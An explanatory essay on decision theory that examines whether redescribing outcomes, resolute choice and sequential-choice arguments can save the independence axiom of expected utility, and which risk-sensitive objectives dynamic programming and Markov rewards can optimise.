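The tests so far described outcomes as sums of money or scores on a goal, and a defender of expected utility can object that these descriptions leave out some of what the agent cares about. The refinement strategy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include all of it, and then check independence again.

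The usual example is the Allais choices. Many people prefer a small chance of $5 million (L1) to a slightly larger chance of $1 million (L2), but prefer a sure $1 million (L4) to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing (L3). If we describe the outcomes in more detail, the losing outcome of L3 is "nothing, after turning down a sure million", which may be worse than simply getting nothing.

### How bad the regret must be

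Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2 as before, and let the regretted nothing have a utility of −δ. The expected utility of L3 is then

0.1 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01δ = 1.09 − 0.01δ,

which is below the 1 of L4 once δ exceeds 9. L1 and L2 keep their values of 0.20 and 0.11, because that menu has no sure million to turn down. Both common choices now maximise expected utility.

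A δ above 9 means that the regret is more than nine times as bad as missing out on the million. This threshold depends on how much the agent values the top prize. If $5 million is worth k times as much as $1 million, the agent chooses L1 only if k is above 1.1, and L4 only if δ is above 10k − 11. With k at 1.2, any δ above 1 is enough.

The result also depends on what the agent regrets. Suppose one draw from 100 tickets decides what every lottery pays. Ticket 1 pays nothing under L1 and L3 but $1 million under L2 and L4. Tickets 2 to 11 pay $5 million under L1 and L3 and $1 million under L2 and L4. Each of the other 89 tickets pays the same under L1 as under L2, and the same under L3 as under L4. Someone who chose L1 and sees ticket 1 drawn knows that L2 would have paid $1 million. If that knowledge causes the regret, L1 loses 0.01δ just as L3 does, and it beats L2 only when δ is below 9.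 Choosing L4 over L3 requires δ above 9, so no δ fits both choices.

The loss must therefore come from having given up a guarantee. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) interpret the choices this way in *Counterfactual Desirability*. On their account, someone who loses with the riskier of two long shots reasons that the safer one would probably have paid nothing too.

### Redescription without limits

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, every rule that scores lotteries becomes expected utility. Let V(L) be the score that some rule gives to lottery L, and treat "x as the result of L" as a separate outcome for every payoff x and lottery L. Give each of these outcomes the utility

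u(x, L) = V(L).

Every outcome of L has utility V(L), so their average is also V(L), whatever the probabilities. For the mean-variance agent with λ = 0.01, "0 from the fifty-fifty gamble" and "100 from the fifty-fifty gamble" both have utility 25. The same construction works for the median rule, the worst-case rule, or a rule that prefers lotteries with more odd-numbered payoffs. If outcomes may be described this way, the answer on (b) is yes whenever the answer on (a) is yes. If the description may also mention the menu, even minimax regret can be rewritten this way.

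The utilities are also almost arbitrary. Instead of 25 and 25, we could give the two outcomes 0 and 50, or −50 and 100. We can't infer the agent's probabilities from its choices either, since any probability fits them with suitable utilities. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation. No two lotteries share an outcome, so we can't use the agent's ranking of two lotteries to predict how it will rank two others.

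If each outcome's description includes the lottery it came from, a sure 25 and "25 from a coin flip between 25 and 0" are different outcomes, so the agent may value them however it likes. The independence axiom then doesn't rule out any ranking of the lotteries an agent can actually face. The Stanford Encyclopedia associates the objection that this makes the axiom trivial with the philosopher James Dreier.

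We could try to give the axiom some force by asking the agent to rank every lottery over the finer outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Many of those lotteries are impossible. L3 has a 1% chance of paying nothing, so nobody can have a 50% chance of "nothing from L3". It is also impossible to receive "nothing, after turning down a sure million" without having been offered the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this second worry, about preferences over impossible objects, to John Broome. This impossibility makes δ hard to measure, because we cannot freely offer the regretted outcome as a prize and ask which gamble is equally good. We have to infer δ from choices like Allais's by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the claim we wanted to test.

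### Broome's limit

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An agent can't excuse a violation of independence by pointing to the colour of the winning ticket, because the colour gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

Under this principle, the Allais choices do not violate independence if regret makes it rational to prefer one way of winning nothing to another, because the outcomes then differ. If regret doesn't make that preference rational, rationality requires indifference between the two ways of winning nothing, so the choices violate independence and are irrational. In both cases, independence remains a requirement of rationality.

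This argument assumes that rationality can require indifference between outcomes, not just consistent preferences. It also assumes that what never happened can affect the value of an outcome only through something that did happen, such as a feeling of regret. Bradley and Stefánsson reject this second assumption, but they quote Broome asking how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

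In practice, the principle cannot settle a dispute about risk, because applying it depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Suppose a person feels no regret but wants a guaranteed minimum for its own sake. Someone who finds this reasonable will treat the same payoff with and without the guarantee as different outcomes, and so count her as an expected-utility maximiser, while someone who finds it unreasonable will use the same principle to call her irrational.

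### Pettigrew's recasting

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, instead uses a formula to limit redescription. He argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that risk-weighted expected utility permits, if we assign utilities to each outcome together with the act that produces it. His earlier post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), gives the derivation.

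Pettigrew takes the weight that the risk-weighted rule gives an outcome, divides it by the outcome's probability and calls the result s. The lottery's value is then the sum, over its outcomes, of

probability × s × utility.

Buchak's reading combines s with the probability, while Pettigrew's combines it with the utility. On Pettigrew's reading, the agent therefore uses ordinary probabilities but values "x from this lottery" at s times the value of x received for certain.

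If r(p) = p², s is the chance of getting at least the outcome plus the chance of getting more. In the fifty-fifty gamble on 50 or 100, s is 1.5 for the 50 and 0.5 for the 100. With utility equal to money, the new utilities are 75 and 50, which average 62.5, the gamble's risk-weighted value. Pettigrew finds these values of s intuitive because a cautious agent who gets the worst outcome was guaranteed at least that much and had a chance of more, whereas one who gets the best outcome knows she was lucky.

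The formula avoids proliferation because r determines s for every lottery, and the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the original utilities up to a choice of unit and zero. Buchak had doubted that any such formula could be consistent, because two equally good outcomes can be ranked in either order. For example, if they have chances of 20% and 10%, and a better prize has a chance of 40%, one order gives them factors of 1.2 and 0.9, while the other gives 1 and 1.3. Pettigrew treats equally good outcomes as a group, so both get a factor of 1.1, and Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

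Pettigrew wants the expected-utility form because he thinks the value of an act should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that good estimates are expectations. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* illustrates Pettigrew's argument with a coin flip. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or 0, and not betting gives 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second.

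As Buchak points out, this does not mean that the second agent chooses a dominated option. Its figure for the losing bet is closer to the truth than the first agent's. The result depends on how we measure error, because both agents are off by 100 if we add up plain distances instead of squares. An agent could also agree that 50 is the best estimate of what each bet will pay and still prefer a sure 50. Its score of 25 would then not be an estimate of what the bet will pay.

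### Buchak's reply

Buchak has two objections to the recasting itself. The first is that decision theory describes how people choose means to their ends, so utility should attach only to ends. Pettigrew's pairs combine an end with a means. Pettigrew answers that the true outcome of choosing a safe option is "£50 as a result of choosing the safe option". He also uses Bernard Williams's example of a person who reasonably thinks it worse to kill someone than for a third party to kill the same person. He sees no reason why the act can't also matter in a gamble if it can matter there.

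The analogy is incomplete. The person in Williams's example wants not to be the killer, and would want that in other situations too. It is less clear what the agent wants when "50 from the gamble" has a utility of 75 and "100 from the gamble" has a utility of 50.

Her other objection concerns these numbers, which, taken literally, rank the worse prize above the better one. The ranking also depends on where we set the zero of utility, which is supposed to be arbitrary. If we subtract 50 from the original utilities, the prizes are worth 0 and 50, and multiplying by 1.5 and 0.5 gives 0 and 25. The better prize now ranks higher, although the agent's preferences between lotteries have not changed. Buchak gives a similar example and concludes that the new utility is a muddle of two attitudes, how much the agent wants each prize and how much weight it gives to worse cases.

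How serious this problem is depends on what utility represents. If an agent really ranks "50 from the gamble" against "100 from the gamble", Pettigrew's function can't represent that ranking. But many decision theorists treat utility only as a summary of preferences among available options, and no option lets the agent choose which prize the gamble pays. They can accept that the order of the pairs means nothing, but then they can't claim that the recast utilities explain the agent's choices by what it wants.

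### What might have been, and chances

Bradley and Stefánsson enlarge the outcomes for a different reason. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to one kidney. A hospital may reasonably prefer a fair draw to giving the kidney to either of them outright. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the draw's expected utility is an average of their utilities, so it can't exceed both. Risk-weighted utility can't produce this preference either, because it also gives a lottery a value between those of its best and worst prizes.

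Their solution builds on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent values propositions. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" can then be worth 1.2, while "Bob gets it, and would have got it on tails too" is worth 1. If the matching propositions about Ann have the same values, the draw is worth 1.2, more than giving the kidney directly to either of them. In the Allais case, winning nothing is worse if the agent would definitely have won something by choosing differently.

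They do not call this expected utility, a term they reserve for theories that assume a separability condition such as independence. They prove that expected utility also requires ethical actualism, their term for the assumption that only what actually happens matters. Given Jeffrey's other assumptions, separability and ethical actualism are together sufficient for expected utility. Pettigrew still uses the name "expected utility" after a similar enlargement of outcomes, so part of their disagreement with him is about the name.

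Jeffrey's averaging combines the possibilities but doesn't determine how much a missed possibility should count. The extra 0.2 for fairness and the loss from a missed guarantee are both free parameters. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to all the outcomes that could have occurred, which also makes the Allais choices consistent. When the paper translates these preferences back into preferences over what actually happens, the resulting preferences can depend on the menu and the context.

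In other work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Stefánsson and Bradley let agents care about chances themselves. A 50% chance of $100 need not be half as desirable as $100, and an agent may care what the chance was even after winning. If desirability can be any function of the chances, every rule that depends only on outcomes and their probabilities can again be rewritten as maximising desirability, as long as the agent knows the chances. If the agent does not know them, Jeffrey's theory predicts that it will value a gamble at the average of the gamble's desirabilities under each possible chance, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each chance is.

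Suppose an agent values a known chance p of winning 100 at 100p², and thinks Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls is equally likely to hold no black balls or 60. A bet on red has a known chance of 1/3, so it is worth about 11. A bet on black has a chance of either 0 or 2/3, so it is worth either 0 or about 44, which averages about 22. The agent should therefore bet on black, whereas most people bet on red. If the agent instead valued chances at 100√p, it would bet on red, because red would be worth about 58 and black about 41.

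### When a redescription has content

A redescription has content if it fixes the utilities in enough other lotteries or menus that some further choice could prove it wrong. To check this, we write down what the new outcome depends on, estimate its utility from one set of choices, and predict a choice outside that set.

One of the economist Amartya Sen's examples passes easily. A guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the apple when it is the only one. If we distinguish "an apple" from "the last apple, taken in company", we can predict that the guest will also leave the last biscuit, and will eat the last apple when alone. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine Sen's cases alongside Allais's and Ellsberg's.

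The regret account of the Allais choices also passes if δ is a fixed loss that applies only when the agent turns down a sure million. In the table, δ is 10, and the other agent has the same utilities for money but uses r(p) = p². Both agents choose L1 and L4.

| New choice | Fixed regret, δ = 10 | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $1 million, or a 90% chance of $5 million | sure million (1 against 0.8) | gamble (1.62 against 1) |
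| 99.9% chance of $1 million, or L3 | L3 (1.09 against 0.999) | 99.9% chance (0.998 against 0.990) |

Any δ above 9 gives the same predictions for the first agent. If that agent takes the 90% chance of $5 million, the account is wrong. A defender might then suggest that regret is weaker when the chance of losing was larger, which lets δ vary with the lottery. This suggestion has content only if the defender gives a formula for how δ varies. If the defender picks a new δ after each choice, the account only restates what the agent did.

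Pettigrew's version also makes testable predictions, but they are exactly those in the risk-weighted column, because r determines every factor s. No choice between lotteries can therefore be evidence for his description over Buchak's. Like Pettigrew, Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli consider this "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and he accepts that a rule that assigns utilities only to material goods may be more convenient for some purposes.

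The construction u(x, L) = V(L) makes no predictions of its own. If we know V, we can predict the agent's choices from V directly, and if we don't, the construction fits whatever the agent does.

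## Checking the objective over a sequence of choices

An agent wins 100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 30 and a second coin flip for 0 or 100. Planning to take the second flip gives a 75% chance of 100 overall, and planning to take the 30 gives an even chance of 30 or 100. The table shows how the three agents from the earlier comparison value the two plans before the first flip and the two options after tails.

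| Rule | Plan to take the 30 | Plan to gamble | Sure 30, after tails | Gamble, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility (certainty equivalent) | 59.9 | 56.25 | 30 | 25 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 52.75 | 56.25 | 30 | 25 |
| Risk-weighted utility, probabilities squared | 47.5 | 56.25 | 30 | 25 |

The square-root agent plans to take the 30 and takes it. The other two plan to gamble, but prefer the 30 once the coin has landed tails, so they lack dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a choice, it still prefers the option it planned to choose there.

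The cause is the failure of independence found earlier, now occurring over a sequence of choices. Both plans mix an option fifty-fifty with a sure 100. Under mean minus variance, the mixing subtracts 12.25 from the plan with the 30 but only 6.25 from the plan with the gamble, because 30 is further from 100 than the gamble's mean is. For the risk-weighted agent, raising the chance of 100 from 50% to 75% adds 31.25 to the value of the plan, while a guaranteed minimum of 30 adds 22.5. After tails, the sure 100 is no longer possible, and the guarantee matters more.

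### What the agent would pay to bind itself

Suppose someone offers, before the first flip, to remove the sure 30 from the menu. An agent that expects to take the 30 on tails compares its score without the restriction to its score with it, which is 56.25. Under the mean-variance and risk-weighted rules, a sure payment lowers the score by exactly the amount paid, so the mean-variance agent would pay up to 3.50 for the restriction and the risk-weighted agent up to 8.75. The square-root agent would pay nothing, because the restriction would remove its preferred option.

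These agents also turn down free information. Suppose they can choose between the 30 and the gamble either now or after the first coin has landed. An expected-utility maximiser never loses by waiting, but the other two would pay the same 3.50 and 8.75 to choose now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal among the main worries about theories that reject independence. Buchak accepts that a risk-weighted agent sometimes refuses free information, but argues that doing so can be rational.

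### Three ways to respond

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A naive agent follows its present preference at every step. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

A trader can take money from the naive agent. Suppose the mean-variance agent has a ticket that pays 100 on heads and 30 on tails. Before the flip, the trader offers to replace the 30 with the gamble for a fee of 3. The agent accepts because the trade raises its objective from 52.75 to 53.25. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to swap the gamble back for a sure 30, for a fee of 4. The agent accepts again because a sure 26 scores higher than the gamble, which scores 25. It ends up with 97 on heads or 23 on tails, when it could have kept 100 or 30 by refusing both trades.

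The sophisticated agent foresees the second trade and refuses the first. The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) originally concluded that such agents are immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance. A sophisticated mean-variance agent that pays 3 to have the 30 removed fits this definition, because it pays for a 75% chance of 100 that it could have had for free by gambling on tails. The post's author accepted the correction.

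Another commenter used the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay $100 in town. A sophisticated traveller knows they would have no reason to pay once in town, and the driver, who can tell whether they will pay, leaves them behind. An expected-utility maximiser who reconsiders in town has the same problem, so someone who satisfies independence can still have reason to want to bind themselves.

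The resolute agent gambles on tails as planned. It needs no restriction on its menu and refuses the trader's second offer. The dispute about independence is largely about whether this agent is rational.

### Hammond's argument

*On The Independence Axiom* describes Peter Hammond's 1988 result as the best argument for the axiom. Hammond's two premises are dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which here means that a choice depends only on what is still possible when the agent makes it.

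Suppose an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M when these are its only options. Now suppose a chance device gives the agent this choice with probability p and gives it lottery N otherwise. If the agent reaches the choice, N is no longer possible, so by consequentialism it takes L. By dynamic consistency, it must also have preferred the plan of taking L to the plan of taking M before the device ran. If we also assume that the agent values a plan only for the lottery it produces, then it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N. This holds for any N and any positive p, which is the independence axiom.

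The post accepts the proof that these premises imply independence, but points out that an agent can avoid exploitation without satisfying both. An agent that keeps to its plans can give up consequentialism, violate independence and still refuse the trader. The sophisticated agent keeps consequentialism and carries out its plan, but it doesn't satisfy Hammond's premises either, because that plan isn't the one it ranks highest.

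Machina argued in 1989 that consequentialism begs the question against agents who violate independence. Such an agent cares about how the parts of a gamble combine, and a risk it has already run still matters to it after the outcome is known. This can be reasonable, as when a parent tosses a coin to decide which child gets the last sweet. The child who loses may ask for a second toss, pointing out that the parent prefers tossing to handing over the sweet. If the parent ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, and agree again after the next one. She can refuse because the child has already had a fair chance.

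In the same way, the mean-variance agent can include the 100 that heads would have paid when it evaluates its options after tails. The scores remain 56.25 for the gamble and 52.75 for the 30, so it has no reason to switch.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. If heads had paid 0 instead of 100, gambling on tails would score 6.25 and taking the 30 would score 12.75, so the agent would take the 30. Two such agents with the same money and the same options may choose differently because a coin that has already landed tails would have paid them different amounts on heads. The agent still has one function that ranks complete plans, as in (a), but we cannot use it to predict a choice unless we also know which risks the agent has already taken.

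We also need to know when the agent made its plan. An agent that plans after the coin lands tails takes the 30, while one that planned before the flip gambles. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it depends on a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy. The commenter doubted that the idea works well outside toy examples, which have a clear beginning.

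### Gustafsson's dilemma

Thornley also summarised an objection that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson raised to resolute choice. If the coin lands tails, a resolute agent either still prefers the 30 or has changed its preferences. If it still prefers the 30, it acts against its preferences when it gambles, which seems irrational. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, its success is no defence of its original preferences.

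The post's author replied that an agent's preferences may concern the whole course of events from the start. In that case, the agent never preferred the 30 after tails, so it neither resists a preference nor changes one. This is close to Machina's answer, and it avoids the dilemma if the agent has such preferences. But then the agent's choice of a sure 30 over the gamble in isolation shows only what it prefers when it has run no earlier risk.

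Another commenter thought it odd to condemn money pumps while giving up consequentialism. Money pumps are bad because the agent ends up with less than it could have had, but a resolute agent also passes up an option it would prefer if it considered only what is still possible. In the example, it gives up a sure 30 for a gamble it would otherwise value at 25. The argument for this policy is that it raises the agent's score before the flip from 52.75 to 56.25. The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide the choice.

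An agent can commit to a policy without violating independence. The post cites a comment by Scott Garrabrant, who argued that every derivation of expected utility he knew assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities their observations have ruled out. A reader replied that an agent may choose a whole policy in advance and still rank policies by expected utility. The square-root agent can do this. The mean-variance agent violates independence even when it compares complete policies before the first flip.

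There is little direct evidence that people lose money in this way. One commenter on Armstrong's 2009 LessWrong post, *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argued that stating a preference in an Allais experiment does not commit anyone to a series of trades. Another pointed to gamblers in *The Construction of Preference*, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who did lose money through inconsistent preferences. But those gamblers set prices for bets that conflicted with their choices between the bets, which is a different inconsistency. A commenter on the 2026 post searched briefly for experiments that extract money through the Allais choices and found none.

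### Repeated bets

An agent that expects many gambles may have less reason to care about the risk of each. Suppose it can play n independent copies of the 0-or-100 gamble. The total has a mean of 50n and a variance of 2,500n, so its standard deviation is 50√n. If the agent subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean, the score per gamble is

50 − 25/√n.

The score per gamble rises from 25 for one gamble to 47.5 for a hundred, and approaches the mean of 50 as the number of gambles grows. If the agent instead subtracts 0.01 times the variance, the score per gamble is 50 − 25 = 25, however many gambles it plays. The total variance and the total mean both grow in proportion to the number of gambles, so combining independent gambles doesn't raise the score per gamble.

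The risk-weighted agent behaves more like the first of these. It prefers a sure 30 to one gamble, but it values two gambles together at 62.5, or 31.25 each, so it prefers the pair to a sure 60. For large n, it values n gambles together at about 50 − 28/√n each.

An agent that satisfies independence may still never value repeated gambles at their mean payoff. For example, an agent with exponential utility and κ = 0.02 always maximises expected utility, but it values one copy of the gamble at about 28.3 and n copies at about 28.3n.

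Armstrong proved a general result for agents that may violate independence. He takes a utility function as given and measures means and standard deviations in utility. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- It is not risk-loving, so a lottery with a positive mean μ is never better than a sure μ.
- If a lottery's standard deviation is small enough relative to its mean, the agent values the lottery at almost its mean. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ is better than a sure (1 − ε)μ.

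Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent lotteries, all with the same mean β > 0 and standard deviations below a fixed limit K. Accepting them all gives a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. When n is large enough, K√n is so small relative to nβ that accepting them all is better than a sure (1 − ε)nβ. Refusing more than a fraction ε of the lotteries would give a mean below (1 − ε)nβ, which is worse than that sure amount. So the agent must accept at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. If the means differ but all exceed some positive β, the agent must accept lotteries that account for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total mean.

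The second condition determines which rules the result covers. An agent that subtracts half the standard deviation satisfies it with δ = 2ε. If the agent is offered more than 25 copies of the 0-or-100 gamble, refusing over a tenth of them would be worse than accepting them all. An agent that subtracts 0.01 times the variance fails the condition, because when the standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the mean, the penalty grows with the square of the mean and eventually exceeds the mean. The worst-case rule also fails the condition.

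The economist Paul Samuelson raised an objection to this kind of reasoning in 1963. A colleague had refused a fifty-fifty bet to win $200 or lose $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, he is better off without the last one. The 99th is then effectively the last, so he is better off without that too, and repeating the argument rules out all hundred. Adding bets increases the spread of the total, even though it reduces the spread relative to the mean.

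For an agent that violates independence, the conclusion depends on how it handles a sequence of choices. Suppose each gamble costs 30 and pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the agent scores gambles by subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean net payoff. One gamble scores −5, and two together score about 4.6. If the agent plays the first and then evaluates the second on its own, ignoring the first result, it will refuse the second. A sophisticated agent foresees this and refuses both, as Samuelson argued it should, while a resolute agent sticks to its plan and plays both. Armstrong's result therefore requires the agent to evaluate its future lotteries together and stand by that evaluation.

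### Bets that compound

Armstrong's proof also assumes that the lotteries' returns are added together. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that returns on wealth often compound. Suppose a fair coin raises whatever a player stakes by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each round. But one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds she almost certainly loses nearly all of it. Staking a quarter of her wealth each time maximises its long-run growth rate.

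| Share staked | Mean wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 131.5 | about 0.005 |
| A quarter | about 3.5 | about 1.9 |

A reader asked whether artificial agents that satisfy independence would come to control more resources than others in a free market. Another replied that it depends on the measure, because agents that maximise expected resources do best when compared on expected resources. The better stake in the table also depends on the measure. Staking everything gives a much higher mean because a few extremely lucky players hold almost all the wealth, but the typical player is far better off staking a quarter.

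The post draws on ergodicity economics, an approach developed by the physicist Ole Peters and others, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. This amounts to maximising expected logarithmic utility when gains compound, and expected money when they are additive. The post concludes that such an agent violates independence, because its utility function changes with the process that generates its wealth.

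Several commenters disagreed. One argued that an agent who always maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices. In a long series of small additive bets, each bet changes log wealth almost in proportion to its payoff, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. The author answered that the approach prescribes exact risk neutrality in the additive case. The two rules do lead to different choices when bets are large. Someone with 100 who maximises expected money accepts a coin flip to win 60 or lose 50, whereas someone with logarithmic utility refuses it.

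Another commenter thought the approach violates completeness because no single transformation of wealth suits both additive and compounding lotteries. The author replied that we should apply a different transformation to each. If all of an agent's bets compound, one utility function covers them, and the answer on (b) is yes. If the agent needs different functions for additive and compounding bets, only (c) remains.

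### Which rules can an agent optimise step by step?

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they design agents that act over many steps. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a numerical reward and leads to a new state. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in every state at that step, then uses those results to find the best action in every state at the step before, and so on.

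A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice. In the example with two coins, an agent that does this using mean minus variance takes the 30 after tails and scores 52.75, although another available policy scores 56.25. Working backwards finds the best policy only for rules whose choice at the last step agrees with the best overall plan.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, studied problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting of later rewards. They showed that, among rules that vary continuously with the distribution of total reward, dynamic programming can optimise only those that rank policies the same way as the mean or an exponential utility does.

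The proof uses two conditions that the method imposes on the ranking. First, the ranking must satisfy a form of independence, because the best action in one state must not depend on what would have happened in another. Second, it must not change when the same amount is added to every payoff, because the best action must not depend on the reward collected so far. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, independence and continuity together imply that the ranking follows the expected value of some utility function u. If adding a constant c to every payoff never changes the ranking, u(x + c) must equal u(x) up to a choice of unit and zero. The slope of u then changes by the same factor over every interval of length c, which only linear and exponential functions allow.

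Mean minus variance meets the condition on added amounts but violates independence. Square-root utility satisfies independence but violates the condition on added amounts. With nothing in hand, an agent with square-root utility takes a sure 30 over the 0-or-100 gamble. If it has already collected 100, it chooses the gamble, because ending with 100 or 200 has an expected utility of about 12.1, while ending with a sure 130 has a utility of about 11.4. An agent with a fixed utility function may therefore need to consider the rewards it has already collected, as well as future ones, to choose well.

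The theorem doesn't cover quantiles, such as the median, because they are not continuous, but Marthe and colleagues note that they also violate independence and so still can't be optimised step by step. Keeping track of the entire distribution of future rewards, as some learning algorithms do, doesn't increase the number of objectives that can be optimised this way, but it does help with the easier problem of estimating how good a given policy is. For example, we can calculate the variance of a fixed policy's total reward step by step, even though we can't find the policy with the best mean-variance score that way.

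To compute tail averages, algorithms approximate the distribution with a limited number of points. Marthe and colleagues proved that the error grows no faster than the square of the number of steps and shrinks as the number of points increases. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 points, the errors in the averages over the worst 10% and 25% of cases followed this pattern.

Discounting, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive, shortens the list further. Dynamic programming then no longer optimises a fixed exponential utility, but it can still handle discounting by changing the utility function from one step to the next.

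### Adding a running total to the state

The square-root agent's problem disappears if its state includes the money it has collected. It can then apply its utility function to the final total and work backwards as usual, distinguishing a choice made with 0 in hand from the same choice made with 100.

An agent that maximises a tail average, such as the average over the worst half of cases, can change its preference partway through. Before the first flip, it prefers the plan to gamble after tails, because the worst half of that plan's cases averages 50, while the worst half for the plan to take the sure 30 averages 30. After tails, it prefers the sure 30, because the worst half of the gamble's cases pays 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for tail averages has an extra variable c, whose best value for the plan to gamble is 100. If the agent keeps c at 100, its utilities for final payoffs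 of 0, 30 and 100 are −100, −40 and 100. After tails, the gamble then has an expected utility of 0 and the sure 30 has a utility of −40, so the agent still prefers to gamble. In general, the agent can find the best policy for each c by working backwards with the running total in its state, and then pick the c with the highest result.

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed adding the running total for tail averages. Marthe and colleagues say the resulting algorithms are much more computationally demanding in practice, because the total can take a continuous range of values.

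The same method works for mean minus variance, which is also a maximum over a family of expected utilities. The plan to gamble has a mean of 75. If the agent fixes c at 75 and uses the utility function x − 0.01(x − 75)² throughout, the gamble after tails has an expected utility of 18.75, against 9.75 for the 30, so the agent does not switch. If it recalculated c after tails, it would prefer the 30 again. Fixing c at the start is a way of being resolute, and it makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser within this one problem.

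### When one reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a stronger form of the claim that everything reduces to one objective. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and it holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. It goes beyond (b) by requiring the utility of a whole history to be the sum of amounts for its separate steps.

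In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They begin with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions). If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before, so computing it may require remembering the whole history.

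For the reward to depend only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom. Take any step t and any two lotteries A and B over what follows. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function has the form

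u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the step. If γ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts later rewards. The preferences determine γ, so the agent's designer isn't free to choose a discount rate separately.

Exponential utility fits this form when payments are never negative. With u(x) = 1 − exp(−κx), receiving an amount c first gives

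u(c + x) = 1 − exp(−κc) + exp(−κc)u(x).

For a payment c, the reward is 1 − exp(−κc) and the discount factor γ is exp(−κc). With κ = 0.02, a payment of 100 earns a reward of about 0.86 and multiplies the utility of everything afterwards by about 0.14. Square-root utility does not fit this form, because a first payment of 100 reverses the agent's preference between the 30 and the gamble. Any positive γ would leave that preference unchanged, and γ = 0 would make the agent indifferent.

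Some goals fail the fifth axiom even though they don't involve risk. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. Suppose the agent visits each state once and adds up its rewards. The two acceptable policies have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses every combination of state and action exactly once. So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the second state records the agent's first action, rewarding the opposite action there solves the problem.

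Bowling and colleagues treat variance penalties in a similar way. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent prefers the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state. Enlarging the state works in this environment, where the agent can fix c at 1. But mean minus variance also violates independence, so a different environment may need a different c and hence a different reward.

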